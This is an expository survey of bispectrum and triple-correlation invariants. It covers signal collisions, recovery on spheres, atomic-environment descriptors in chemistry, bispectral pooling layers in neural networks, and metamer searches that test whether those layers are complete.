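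A signal with zero Fourier coefficients can still be determined by its bispectrum up to a shift. The signal (1,0,1,0) has the coefficients 2, 0, 2 and 0. Any real signal with the same bispectrum must have Y(0) = 2, Y(1) = Y(3) = 0 and Y(2) = 2 or −2, which leaves only (1,0,1,0) and its shift (0,1,0,1). The frequencies 0 and 2 are closed under addition modulo 4, unlike 0, 1 and 3 (since 1 + 1 = 2), so the bispectrum still relates their coefficients.

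*Orbit recovery from invariants of low degree in representations of finite groups* (2025) shows that invariants up to degree three determine a signal's orbit if the members of the orbit are linearly independent. The four shifts of (2,1,0,1) are not linearly independent, because they all satisfy x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3) = 0. The signal (1,0,1,0) also fails this condition but has no harmful collision.

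### Probability zero and an adversary

For Edidin and Satriano, "generic" means that all the orbits that cannot be recovered lie in a set that is defined by polynomial equations and is smaller than the whole space. Sanborn and Miolane argue that real images avoid such a set, which is reasonable for inputs drawn at random from a continuous distribution but doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

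On four places, the adversary only has to satisfy x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3) = 0, so it can choose three entries freely and solve for the fourth. It can also start from a given signal. For example, removing the alternating part of (3,1,0,0) gives (2.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1 from the original. The adversary can then change the phase of X(1) freely without affecting the bispectrum. A defender could add noise after the adversary has chosen the input, but this turns an exact collision into a near-collision.

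The measure-zero argument is weaker still for digital data. If the four entries are independent random whole numbers from 0 to 255, about one signal in 384 satisfies the equation exactly. Two whole-number signals can also have exactly the same bispectrum, as (10,5,0,5) and (8,9,2,1) do. In both, the entries add up to 20, their squares to 150 and their cubes to 1,250, and the triple correlation T(1,1) is 750. Their orbit distance is √20, about 4.47.

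### Higher-order correlations

Invariants of order four separate the first pair. The product X(1)⁴ doesn't change under shifts, since its frequencies add up to 4, which is 0 modulo 4. It equals 16e^(4iφ), which is 16 for φ = 0 and −16 for φ = π/4.

Order four is not enough for longer cycles. The signals m + cos(2πj/N + φ) on a cycle of N places have only three non-zero coefficients, X(0), X(1) and X(N − 1), and φ first appears in the product of N copies of X(1). Invariants of order below N therefore have the same values for every φ, so no fixed order is enough for real signals on cycles of every length.

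For rational signals, by contrast, order six is always enough. Grünbaum and Moore proved this in 1995 for cyclic sequences whose entries do not add up to zero, and showed that order four is enough when N is odd. Domina and Ceriotti (2026) cite this theorem in *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors* because it seems to conflict with some of their own examples.

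If a signal of length N has rational entries, its Fourier coefficients vanish in groups. When X(k) is zero, so is every coefficient whose frequency has the same greatest common divisor with N. If N is prime, the coefficients other than X(0) are therefore either all zero, which makes the signal constant, or all nonzero. In both cases the bispectrum determines the signal up to a cyclic shift, as long as its entries do not add up to zero.

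The same rule limits the single-wave signals that defeated every fixed order above. They can have rational entries only on short cycles, the longest of which has six places. On that cycle, the signals

(15,8,1,1,8,15) and (16,11,3,0,5,13)

agree in every autocorrelation up to order five without being shifts of each other. The sums of their first, second, third, fourth and fifth powers are all equal, and the sums of their sixth powers differ.

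### Functions on a sphere

For a picture on a sphere, the Fourier coefficients are vectors instead of invertible matrices. The vector F(ℓ) contains the 2ℓ + 1 coefficients of the spherical harmonics of degree ℓ, which are the sphere's counterparts of waves. The completeness proof requires exactly one unitary matrix that takes each coefficient of one signal to the corresponding coefficient of the other, but this matrix is not unique when the coefficients are vectors. For example, infinitely many rotations take one arrow in space to another of equal length. The proof therefore fails on the sphere, although its conclusion might still be true.

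For the rotation group, Kakarala also proved a version for band-limited functions, whose coefficients vanish above some degree L. According to Edidin and Satriano, his result does not distinguish a function from its mirror image, an ambiguity their theorem removes. Neither result settles the case of functions on a single sphere.

One can try to rebuild a spherical signal from its bispectrum one degree at a time. Each entry β(ℓ₁,ℓ₂,ℓ) is a single number, defined when none of its three degrees exceeds the sum of the other two. Once the lower degrees are known, an entry that combines two of them with degree ℓ gives one linear equation for the 2ℓ + 1 unknowns in F(ℓ). Mathe and colleagues count only 16 usable equations each for degrees 8 and 9, which have 17 and 19 unknowns. From degree 10 on, there are enough equations.

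The same threshold appears in the theory. Bendory, Edidin and colleagues (2025) report a proof in *Orbit recovery for spherical functions* that for L of at least 10, invariants up to degree three determine a generic signal on one sphere up to a finite list of orbits. This fails for smaller L. Nobody has proved that the list has only one member, even for large L.

More is known about functions in three-dimensional space, which can be sampled on several concentric spheres. Bendory and colleagues proved that three spheres are enough to recover a generic signal up to rotation for any L. With three spheres, the coefficients of degree 1 form a 3 by 3 matrix, which is usually invertible, and from degree 6 on there are always enough linear equations to find the coefficients of the next degree. With fewer than three spheres, recovery fails for some small L. The theorem doesn't cover symmetric objects,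 although the algorithm did reconstruct two approximately symmetric molecules.

Shaska and Beshaj (2026), in *Decoy and disclosure radii of invariant shape descriptors*, consider an adversary who exploits these gaps. A recogniser stores the rotation-invariant descriptor of a three-dimensional object, and the adversary looks for a decoy, a different shape with the same descriptor. The paper's standard descriptor contains the power in each degree, the entries β with an even sum of degrees, and three further invariants of the degree-3 part. If n coefficients describe the shape and the descriptor has generic rank r, meaning it changes in r independent directions, then the decoys for a typical shape form a family of dimension n − 3 − r, where the 3 accounts for rotations.

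At L = 4, 6 and 8, the continuous families of decoys have dimension 5, 13 and 20, so decoys exist near almost every shape. One computed pair at L = 6 agrees in all 32 invariants to a relative precision of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, yet its orbit distance is at least 0.87 times the size of the original's coefficient vector. The continuous families disappear only at L = 16, or at L = 10 if the descriptor also includes the entries with an odd sum of degrees.

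A decoy can share some important properties with the original shape. When the mean radius is fixed, the standard descriptor determines a shape's volume exactly. For a radar model of the asteroid Bennu, it gave the correct volume but left the safe keep-out radius uncertain by more than 7 metres. It also did not distinguish the asteroid from its mirror image.

### Why the mirror image is hard to exclude

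Reflecting a signal on the sphere leaves β(ℓ₁,ℓ₂,ℓ₃) unchanged if the sum of the three degrees is even and reverses its sign if the sum is odd. Only entries with an odd sum can therefore differ between a signal and its reflection, and many of these are zero for every real signal. An entry with an odd sum is zero whenever two of its degrees are equal, because exchanging them puts the same vector in both places, which leaves the value unchanged, but also reverses the sign of the coupling coefficients, which negates it.

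The simplest case is β(1,1,1), which is zero because it is proportional to the signed volume of a box whose three edges are the same vector F(1).

An entry can therefore detect a reflection only if its three degrees are different and have an odd sum. No degree can exceed the sum of the other two, which rules out 1, 2 and 4, so the first entry that qualifies is β(2,3,4). A picture with no harmonics above degree 3 therefore always has the same bispectrum as its reflection, although the two are generally not rotations of each other. Shaska and Beshaj find that the odd entries distinguish generic shapes from their reflections once L is at least 4.

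With three concentric spheres, the problem already disappears at degree 1. The box can then have three different edges, one from each sphere, and the sign of its volume shows the handedness. Bendory and colleagues use this sign to choose between the two mirror images before they compute the higher degrees.

### Atomic environments

Machine-learning models in chemistry often describe an atom by the positions of its neighbours. The description should not change when the molecule rotates or identical atoms swap places, and often it should not change under reflection. *On representing chemical environments* (Bartók, Kondor and Csányi, 2013) described the infinite list of bispectrum components as over-complete, meaning more than enough to determine the environment up to these symmetries. Many researchers came to believe that even the power spectrum was sufficient.

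Pozdnyakov, Willatt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, gave counterexamples to both. For atomic structures, the power spectrum is equivalent to an unordered list of the triangles formed by the central atom and two neighbours, and the bispectrum to a list of the tetrahedra formed with three neighbours. Neither list records which triangles or tetrahedra share an atom.

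Their simplest pair has four neighbours on a circle around the central atom. For example, the neighbours can sit at corners of a regular octagon, at 0°, 45°, 135° and 180° in one environment and at 0°, 45°, 90° and 225° in the other. The angles between pairs of neighbours are 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180° in both, so the power spectra are equal, yet no rotation or reflection turns one environment into the other.

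They also found pairs with equal bispectra. The two structures in one pair are mirror images. The bispectrum can in principle distinguish mirror images, but it does not here because every tetrahedron in these structures is its own mirror image. This pair is a collision only if reflections do not count as symmetries. In another pair, with one ring of atoms twisted relative to another, the structures differ even if reflections count as symmetries.

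These examples are consistent with the theorems about generic functions, because environments with a handful of point-like atoms form a set of measure zero among all functions on space. A property of almost all functions may therefore fail for many of these environments. For four neighbours, the space of environments has nine dimensions, and the known family of pairs with equal power spectra has seven.

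Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured how such collisions affected learned models of methane, CH₄. Along one family of colliding and nearly colliding shapes, a model that used the power spectrum around the carbon atom had an energy error of 12 kcal/mol. Adding power spectra centred on the hydrogen atoms reduced the error to 0.027 kcal/mol, and a model that used the carbon-centred bispectrum had an error of 0.011 kcal/mol.

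They then trained neural networks on about 3 million random methane shapes, no two of which collided exactly. The accuracy of the power-spectrum network still levelled off as the training set grew, and switching to the bispectrum cut the error by 40%, to about 0.5 kcal/mol. They attribute the plateau to pairs that almost collide, so the existence of exact collisions can harm a model even when its training data contain none.

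In *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations*, Nigam, Pozdnyakov and colleagues (2024) built 4,000 pairs of eight-atom boron clusters with equal bispectra. The two clusters in each pair differed in energy, typically by about a quarter of an electronvolt, but a neural network that took the central atom's bispectrum as input predicted the same energy for both. Its error on the energy differences was 100% of their standard deviation.

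They addressed this by describing all the neighbours relative to two chosen ones and passing this description through a nonlinear layer before summing over the choices. This keeps measurements that share atoms together, and it reduced the error to about 20%. With a linear layer instead, the sum contains only the information in the bispectrum, and the error returned to 100%.

### Agreement on clusters of up to seven neighbours

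All these pairs differ once the list includes clusters of four neighbours. Domina and Ceriotti asked whether any other pair could still match, and found much stronger examples with the help of the language models Claude and Codex. The models found the same problem in a paper on music theory. In 2011, Mandereau and colleagues had described two 18-note patterns in a 36-tone scale that contain every type of four-note pattern equally often, although neither transposition nor inversion turns one into the other. If the tones represent positions on a ring around a central atom, the patterns describe two environments that agree on all clusters of up to four neighbours.

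The strongest results came from long conversations with the models. In 32 unsupervised runs, with instructions to ignore anything published after 2019, the models mostly returned weaker examples, and none produced the full bispectrum pair from 2020.

Larger rings go further. One of them has 154 = 2 × 7 × 11 places and combines two small patterns:

1. Take a pattern P of three places on a ring of 7 and a pattern Q of three places on a ring of 11, neither of which is a rotation of its own mirror image. On the ring of 7, P has to be the pattern {0,1,3} or its reflection, up to rotation.
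2. Put an atom on an even-numbered place of the large ring if its remainder on division by 7 belongs to P. Put one on an odd-numbered place if its remainder on division by 11 belongs to Q. This gives 33 + 21 = 54 atoms.
3. For the second environment, reflect P and leave Q as it is.

In three dimensions, turning a flat ring over reverses it, so an invariant of the ring cannot depend on the direction in which it is read. Each Fourier product therefore contributes only its real part. Here every non-zero product is a real number times a factor p from the first pattern, P, and a factor q from the second. Reflecting P replaces p by its complex conjugate, which changes the real part of pq only if neither p nor q is real. For these patterns, each factor needs at least three coefficients to have an imaginary part, so the two environments agree on all clusters of up to five neighbours and first differ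 at six.

The largest example has 9,912 atoms on 20,790 places. Its two environments agree on every cluster of up to seven neighbours and first differ at eight. Each contains about 1.86 × 10²⁴ clusters of seven neighbours, so Domina and Ceriotti proved the agreement with the argument above instead of counting them.

The theorem of Grünbaum and Moore still holds for these rings. It assumes the full complex products, which distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise, whereas the atomic invariants of a flat ring keep only the real parts. A related theorem by Pebody guarantees that the direction of each small pattern can be detected at order six or lower. Detecting the directions of two patterns at once may require a higher order, but never more than twelve.

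The examples differ in the symmetries they assume:

| Pair | Agrees on clusters of up to | Members differ under | Also collides if the invariants can detect handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four atoms on a circle (Pozdnyakov and colleagues) | 2 neighbours | rotations and reflections | yes |
| Mirror-image pair (Pozdnyakov and colleagues) | 3 neighbours | rotations only | yes |
| Twisted rings (Pozdnyakov and colleagues) | 3 neighbours | rotations and reflections | yes |
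| Two parallel rings of 18 atoms (Domina and Ceriotti) | 4 neighbours | rotations and reflections | yes |
| Cluster of 26 atoms (Domina and Ceriotti) | 5 neighbours | rotations and reflections | no, differs at 3 |
| Flat ring of 9,912 atoms (Domina and Ceriotti) | 7 neighbours | rotations and reflections | yes |

Domina and Ceriotti acknowledge that their high-order examples look nothing like plausible molecules. But they also describe a much smaller collision that affects any descriptor with limited angular resolution, which includes all practical ones. It consists of a regular ring of 9 atoms and a regular ring of 10 atoms on the same axis, at different radii or heights. The symmetry of the first ring cancels every angular frequency except multiples of 9, and the symmetry of the second cancels every frequency except multiples of 10. If the descriptor keeps harmonics up to degree 10, an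 invariant can depend on the angle between the rings only if it balances ten factors of frequency 9 against nine factors of frequency 10, which requires order 19. At any lower order, turning one ring relative to the other doesn't change the descriptor, even though the new arrangement is congruent to the original only if the turn is a multiple of 4°.

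## What a bispectral layer guarantees inside a network

Kakarala's theorem applies to the signal that enters the bispectrum. In a network, earlier layers compute this signal from the image, and a classifier processes the bispectrum's output. Two images can therefore collide even if the bispectrum loses nothing, because the earlier layers or the classifier may merge them. How far the guarantee extends to images depends on the design of the whole network.

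### Learning the group from examples

*Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that learns from its training data which group it should be invariant to. The labels identify which images are transformed copies of the same original, but not which transformations connect them.

The network has two layers. The first multiplies the input x by a square complex matrix W, which training adjusts. If the rows of W were the waves of the Fourier transform, each product W_i x would be a Fourier coefficient X(i), and the second layer could multiply X(i), X(j) and the conjugate of X(i + j). When the group is unknown, however, nobody knows which row plays the part of i + j. Sanborn and colleagues get around this by computing that row from the other two. Multiplying the waves i and j entry by entry gives the wave i + j, and the irreps of every commutative group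 combine in the same way. The second layer therefore computes

β(i,j) = (W_i x)(W_j x)((W_i ∘ W_j) x)*,

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This layer has no weights of its own, so everything the network learns is in W.

Products of three numbers can become very large or very small, so the network rescales its output vector to length 1. Multiplying a signal by a positive number c multiplies its bispectrum by c³, and the rescaling removes this factor, so (3,1,0,0) and (6,2,0,0) get the same features. Sanborn and colleagues prove that, for the exact bispectrum and generic signals, the rescaling adds no other collisions. These collisions do no harm in their training data, where all images have the same standard deviation, but they would matter in a task that depends on overall brightness.

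Training minimises a loss with two terms. For each image x_a they are

Σ ‖β(x_a) − β(x_b)‖² + γ ‖x_a − W†W x_a‖²,

where the sum runs over the images x_b in the same orbit, W† is the conjugate transpose of W and the number γ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the features of an orbit together. On its own, it would also accept useless weights. If every row of W were constant, for example, the features would depend only on the sum of the pixels, which is invariant to shifts but tells almost nothing about the image. The second term prevents this because W†W x equals x for every input only if W preserves all the information. After each update, the training procedure also rescales the rows of W to length 1, which pushes W towards a unitary matrix.

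Sanborn and colleagues trained the network on 100 patches of natural photographs, each 16 by 16 pixels, so W had 256 rows and 256 columns. In one experiment, they used all 256 cyclic translations of each patch, and the rows of W converged to the two-dimensional waves of the Fourier transform. In another, they cropped the patches to a disk and used a random 30% of the 360 rotations by whole degrees, and the rows came to resemble disk harmonics. The triple products still work for these patterns, because multiplying a pattern with i cycles around the centre by one with j cycles gives a pattern with i + j cycles. Both networks were also invariant on handwritten digits, although they were trained only on natural photographs.

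One can also recover the group's structure from the learned weights. A group table lists the combination of every pair of members. The irreps of a finite commutative group form a group with the same structure, so one can fill in the table from W by multiplying rows i and j entry by entry, finding the row k most similar to the result, and writing k in the cell for i and j. There are three commutative groups with eight members: the cyclic group and two products of smaller cyclic groups. Sanborn and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of 100 random signals for each group, and all three recovered tables were correct up to the naming of the members.

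Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, proved a theorem that explains why the waves appear. In the cyclic case, shifting the input has the same effect on the products W_i x as shifting every row of W the other way, so if the network is invariant, the shifted rows must compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem applies to networks in which two weight matrices with equally long rows can compute the same function only if each row of one is the corresponding row of the other times a complex number of size 1. Shifting a row by one place therefore multiplies it by some number c. After N shifts the row is back where it started, so c to the power N is 1 and the row must be one of the waves. If the rows are also orthogonal, each wave occurs exactly once. For non-commutative groups, unitary matrices replace c and irreps replace the waves.

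The theorem assumes an invariant network, so it does not guarantee that training will find one. Marchetti and colleagues also proved that one can still recover the correct group table from the weights if the network is only nearly invariant and the rows are nearly orthonormal, within certain bounds. Errors this small do not change which row is the best match, so a correct table is weak evidence that the invariance is exact.

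### Replacing the pooling step

When the group is known in advance, as in the group-equivariant networks of Cohen and Welling, only the pooling step has to change. Sanborn and Miolane replaced the maximum with the triple correlation. Their network for rotated digits has three stages:

1. It compares the image with 24 filters in each of eight orientations. The filters are as large as the image and do not slide across it, so each filter gives a feature map of eight numbers.
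2. It computes the triple correlation of each feature map. This has 64 values, but many are equal by symmetry, which leaves 15 per filter and 360 in all.
3. A classifier with three hidden layers of 64 units assigns the digit.

Sanborn and Miolane compare it with a network that takes the maximum in the second stage, so its classifier receives 24 numbers instead of 360. They widened the first hidden layer of this classifier to 275 units to give both networks a similar number of weights. This network also applies a ReLU before pooling, which the other does not need because the triple correlation is already nonlinear.

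Mataigne and colleagues kept this architecture and put their selective bispectrum in the second stage. It gives eight complex numbers per filter for eight rotations. As they increased the number of rotations, training time grew linearly for the selective bispectrum and the maximum, but quadratically for the triple correlation.

### What the filters discard

Mataigne and colleagues used digits at their original size of 28 by 28 (784 pixels). With 24 filters in eight orientations, the feature maps contain 192 numbers. Once training has fixed the filters, each number is a weighted sum of the pixels, perhaps plus a constant. A linear map from 784 dimensions to 192 sends at least 784 − 192 = 592 independent directions to zero. Adding any combination of these directions to an image leaves the feature maps unchanged, so the pooled output is also unchanged, whichever pooling is used. Preserving the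 whole image would take at least 784 / 8 = 98 filters.

The same count gives different results for other networks:

| Network | Pixels or voxels | Numbers in the feature maps | Directions lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 24 filters (Mataigne and colleagues) | 784 | 24 × 8 = 192 | 592 |
| Rotated and reflected digits, 4 filters (Mataigne and colleagues) | 784 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 720 |
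| Rotated digits, 24 filters (Sanborn and Miolane) | 256 | 24 × 8 = 192 | 64 |
| Rotated 3D objects, 24 filters (Sanborn and Miolane) | 1,000 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 424 |

Sanborn and Miolane shrink the digit images to 16 by 16 pixels, so their networks lose fewer directions on them. In their networks that also cover reflections, the feature maps contain more numbers than the image has pixels or voxels, so the count does not force any loss. The same is true of a Bispectral Neural Network, because its matrix W is square. All these figures are lower bounds, since filters that are combinations of one another lose more. Deeper networks also lose information through ReLUs and subsampling before the pooling step.

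A dimension count does not show whether the lost directions matter. Some of them may involve only the corners of the image, which are black in nearly every digit. The network with four filters loses at least 720 of 784 directions and still classifies 96% of the digits correctly with the triple correlation, so training evidently preserves the information needed to tell digits apart. But an adversary can also make changes that never occur in the data. The main restriction is that pixel values must stay between black and white, which rules out some changes to an image with a pure black background.

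Mataigne and colleagues argue that a network with a bispectral layer gives the same output only for inputs in the same orbit, so nobody can fool it. They test this on feature maps and regard that as equivalent to testing on images, because the filtering step is equivariant. But the two tests are equivalent only if the filtering step also gives different images different feature maps, which it cannot do with 24 filters.

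For spherical images, Mathe and colleagues deliberately discard information before computing the invariant. They sample each image at 64 by 128 points and keep only the harmonics up to degree 15. This reduces 8,192 values to 256 coefficients and removes mostly fine detail.

### Filters that violate the theorem's condition

The theorem requires the feature map to have non-zero Fourier coefficients. An unsuitable filter can produce a zero coefficient for every image, even when the images are noisy.

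A filter that looks the same after a half turn, such as a detector for straight bars through the centre, responds equally in opposite orientations. Over four quarter turns, its feature map therefore always has the form (p,q,p,q), and X(1) and X(3) are always zero. The full bispectrum can still identify the orbit of such a signal, as it did for (1,0,1,0), but the selective bispectrum cannot, because X(1) is a factor of all its entries except B(0,0). For example, the four selected entries are 512, 0, 0 and 0 for both (3,1,3,1) and (2,2,2,2), although max pooling would have separated these two feature maps.

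Edge detectors cause a different problem. The triple correlation of an ideal edge detector's feature map is zero for every image. The detector is light on one side and dark on the other, so a half turn reverses the sign of its response. Each term of the triple correlation is a product of three responses, so the half turn reverses the sign of the triple correlation too. But the triple correlation is invariant, so the half turn must also leave it unchanged, which is only possible if it is zero.

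If the network adds a constant to the responses, the feature map has a non-zero X(0) and otherwise only odd frequencies. Two odd frequencies add up to an even one, where the coefficient is zero, so no entry of the bispectrum can relate the phases of different odd frequencies. The bispectrum therefore determines only X(0) and the power spectrum. The colliding signals (2,1,0,1) and (1.71, 0.29, 0.29, 1.71) from the previous section have this form. Training from random weights will almost never produce a perfectly symmetric filter, but a nearly symmetric one has small coefficients where a perfectly symmetric one has zeros, which leads to a near-collision.

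### Channels that turn separately

Each filter's feature map is one channel of the network. When the image rotates, all channels shift together. The layers of Sanborn and Miolane and of Mataigne and colleagues compute a separate invariant for each channel, so they do not record how the channels are shifted relative to one another.

Suppose that a network has two filters and the group consists of four quarter turns. One image gives the feature maps

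(3,1,0,0) and (3,1,0,0),

and another gives

(3,1,0,0) and (0,3,1,0).

In the second image, only the second channel has shifted. Each channel is in the same orbit as before, so its triple correlation and bispectrum are unchanged. But no single shift applied to both channels takes the first pair of feature maps to the second. Even after the best common shift, the two pairs are √14, or about 3.74, apart. If one filter detects the stem of a letter and the other its hook, the second image shows the same letter with its hook turned by 90 degrees. Cohen and Welling had the same concern about pooling too early, and computing a complete invariant for each channel separately does not remove it.

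With 24 channels and eight rotations, up to 8²³ (about 6 × 10²⁰) relative arrangements of the channels share the same invariants. The filters determine which of these arrangements images can produce. In the network with 784 pixels, if the 192 feature-map values are independent and pixel values are unrestricted, every possible set of feature maps comes from some image, so the collisions are real. In a network with enough filters, the other channels may already determine the image, in which case no change to the image can shift one channel alone.

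Multiplying coefficients from different channels recovers the relative shifts that separate bispectra lose. For two channels with coefficients X₁ and X₂, the product X₁(1)X₂*(1) does not change under a common shift, because the two rotations cancel. If the channels shift by different amounts, the product rotates by the difference. In the example, the product is 10 for the first image and 10i for the second. Since the bispectrum determines each channel up to its own shift, one product for each additional channel is enough if the coefficients at frequency 1 are non-zero. For 24 channels, this adds only 23 complex numbers. For a non-commutative group, the matrix X₁(ρ)X₂(ρ)† has the same invariance.

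The selective disk bispectrum already works this way. A flat image consists of many rings, and a rotation turns all of them together. If each ring had its own invariant, turning one ring alone would change none of these invariants. The disk bispectrum avoids this problem because its products combine coefficients with different radial profiles. Sanborn and Miolane note that their layer treats channels separately and that, in principle, one could combine it with pooling methods that compare channels.

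### The classifier after the layer

A complete invariant gives every orbit its own feature vector, but a class contains many orbits. No rotation turns one person's 4 into another person's, so the classifier has to merge them, and the completeness theorem doesn't restrict what else it merges. Some unwanted collisions are also unavoidable. The first hidden layer in Sanborn and Miolane's network has 64 units, so if the feature maps vary in more than 64 independent directions, a continuous function must give some different orbits the same 64 values.

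The classifier that Sanborn and colleagues attached to their Bispectral Neural Network loses information even earlier. They reduce the network's 32,896 triple products to 500 complex numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The classifier therefore doesn't receive differences between orbits in the remaining directions.

A standard activation function can lower accuracy if it is in the wrong place. Mathe and colleagues applied a ReLU to the bispectral values, followed by a learned linear layer. Bispectral values are often negative, and the ReLU set all of those to zero. Moving the ReLU after the linear layer improved accuracy by four to five percentage points on OrganMNIST3D, a set of three-dimensional organ scans, when they trained on all the data. They recommend that any function applied before the first learned layer be fixed and lose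 no information, such as sign(x) log(1 + |x|), which compresses large values.

Lost information does not fully explain this improvement. Mathe and colleagues checked 200 random signals on the group of 24 cube rotations, and the values that survived the ReLU still determined each signal locally. They suspect the linear layer had difficulty because a different subset of values survived for each input. Mataigne and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the triple correlation outperformed the selective bispectrum in their experiments. Both are complete, which guarantees only that the information is present. The triple correlation repeats that information in many forms, which may make it easier for a small classifier to use.

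### How much accuracy improves

The following table shows the percentage accuracy of networks that differ mainly in their pooling method. The first two rows are averages over four training runs, and the others are averages over ten.

| Images | Filters | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 24 | 95.2 | – | 96.5 | Sanborn and Miolane |
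| Rotated and reflected digits | 24 | 92.2 | – | 93.1 | Sanborn and Miolane |
| Rotated digits | 24 | 96 | 95 | 96 | Mataigne and colleagues |
| Rotated and reflected digits | 4 | 78 | 93 | 96 | Mataigne and colleagues |
| Rotated letters | 24 | 76 | 77 | 80 | Mataigne and colleagues |
| Rotated and reflected letters | 20 | 71 | 74 | 79 | Mataigne and colleagues |

Sanborn and Miolane also tested three-dimensional objects, where the triple correlation improved accuracy by 1.84 points for rotations and 3.49 points when the group included reflections.

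The number of filters makes a large difference. On rotated digits, the maximum is as good as either complete invariant with 24 filters but does much worse with four, though the four-filter comparison also uses a larger group. When Mataigne and colleagues varied the number of filters from 2 to 20, accuracy with two filters fell below 60% for the maximum and stayed above 85% for the complete invariants.

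This is plausible because, with two filters, taking the maximum gives the classifier only two numbers. Each additional filter adds another number, and many incomplete measurements together can separate the digits that occur in practice. Mataigne and colleagues therefore recommend bispectral pooling mainly for networks with few filters.

In 2026, Mathe and colleagues compared pooling methods in deeper networks. They tested networks equivariant to eight rotations on PatchCamelyon, a set of 327,680 images of lymph-node tissue used to test detection of cancer that has spread. They measured the probability that a network ranks a random image with cancer above a random one without. The selective bispectrum scored 0.933 with the full training set. No other method was significantly better or worse, but with three training runs per method, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about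 0.025 or more.

OrganMNIST3D contains 1,742 scans from 11 classes of organs, with 971 used for training. The group here is the 24 rotations of a cube. The selective bispectrum reached an accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 73.6% for max pooling in the same network. The smallest bispectral network, with 0.46 million weights, beat the largest max pooling network, with 6 million, by 2.6 percentage points.

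The advantage disappeared with 250 training examples or fewer. In the largest networks it shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Mathe and colleagues suggest that the bispectrum helped more here than on PatchCamelyon because the maximum keeps only one value in 24 here, compared with one in eight there. They also note that their networks are not competitive overall, since other equivariant networks of similar or smaller size reach 86.6% to 87.9% on the same scans.

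The clearest benefit of completeness comes from Spherical MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. Mathe and colleagues trained on digits in a fixed orientation and tested on randomly rotated ones:

| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.4% |
| Power spectrum and classifier | 77.7% |
| Selective bispectrum and classifier | 95.8% |
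| Spherical convolutional network | 96.1% |

The ordinary network had scored 99.1% on unrotated digits. Enlarging the power spectrum's classifier to 550,000 weights raised accuracy to only 80.1%, while a bispectral classifier with 25,000 weights reached 94.1%. We would expect this result if the power spectrum merges different digits, since no classifier can separate them afterwards. No one has proved that the bispectrum used here is complete, but the experiment only requires it to separate the digits in the data.

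A network can classify accurately and still have many collisions. On rotated digits, the Bispectral Neural Network for rotations, followed by a classifier, reached 98.1% accuracy. E2CNN, an equivariant network with max pooling and the rotation group built in, reached 99.3%, but Sanborn and colleagues found many unrelated images that it cannot tell apart from real digits.

Mathe and colleagues advise against the bispectrum when the relevant symmetry is unknown or involves several groups, because each of their layers is invariant to one specific group. They recommend instead training on transformed copies of the data or using networks with more flexible symmetry. They also advise caution on the sphere when training data are scarce. The spherical convolutional network was 13 points more accurate than the bispectrum with its classifier when trained on 100 digits, and 1.3 points more accurate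 when trained on 12,500. However, the bispectrum took about a quarter of the time per prediction.

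## Searching for collisions by optimisation

One way to find collisions in a trained network is to search for them by optimisation. The search starts from random noise and changes it step by step until its features match those of a target image. If the result is neither the target nor a transformed copy of it, the two images form a collision, or at least a near-collision, since their features match only within some tolerance. Researchers call such a result a metamer, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the method has been used on networks for images and sound as well as graphs.

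### The search procedure

Let F be the network up to the chosen layer, x the target and y the image that changes. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and minimises

L(y) = ‖F(y) − F(x)‖².

The gradient of the squared feature distance ‖F(y) − F(x)‖² with respect to y is 2 Jᵀ(F(y) − F(x)), where the matrix J contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel of y. Each step moves y against this gradient.

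Gradient descent quickly finds a collision for max pooling. Suppose the target is (3,1,0,0), the only feature is the maximum, and the search starts from (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1). Only the largest entry affects the maximum, so gradient descent raises 0.8 to 3 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The result, (0.5, −1.2, 3, 0.1), has the same maximum as the target but is not a shift of it. If F is a complete invariant, then for all but exceptional targets, L(y) is zero only when y is in the target's orbit. The search then either reaches the orbit or fails to reduce the loss to zero.

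Sanborn and colleagues applied this test to their Bispectral Neural Network. They drew the targets from rotated handwritten digits and the starting pixels from a standard normal distribution. Their optimiser was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel separately. It started with a learning rate of 0.1, which they cut to a tenth whenever the loss had stopped improving for 10 epochs, and it ran until convergence. They count the result as a metamer if it meets three conditions:

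1. Its features are within a distance ε of the target's features.
2. The network assigns it to the same class as the target.
3. It is not in the target's orbit.

The paper gives no value for ε, no number of targets and no procedure for checking the third condition. That check requires choosing how to treat differences in brightness and interpolation error. The Bispectral Neural Network rescales its features to length 1, so the overall brightness of y doesn't affect the loss and may differ from the target's when the search ends. Rotating a grid of pixels by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation, so even a perfect result would match a rotated copy of the target only approximately.

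### Results for digits

With the Bispectral Neural Network, every random start converged to the target's orbit. Sanborn and colleagues ran the same search on E2CNN, which has rotations built in, and on Augerino, which learns how far to be invariant to rotations, shifts and other affine transformations of the image. For both, they found many metamers that looked like noise or were unrelated to the target. Some of Augerino's metamers had features of the target, and by the paper's rough estimate, 35% of them looked similar to it.

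Sanborn and Miolane repeated the test with 100 digits and 100 random starts, comparing their triple-correlation layer with max pooling. All 100 searches on the triple-correlation network ended in the target's orbit. On the max pooling network, every digit had metamers that did not resemble it.

| Network | Where the search matched features | Numbers to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bispectral Neural Network | before the classifier | 32,896 (complex) | all in the target's orbit |
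| E2CNN | before the softmax | 10 | many metamers |
| Augerino | before the softmax | 10 | many metamers, about 35% similar to the target |
| Triple correlation, eight rotations | before the classifier | 360 | all in the target's orbit |
| Max pooling, eight rotations | before the classifier | 24 | metamers for every target |

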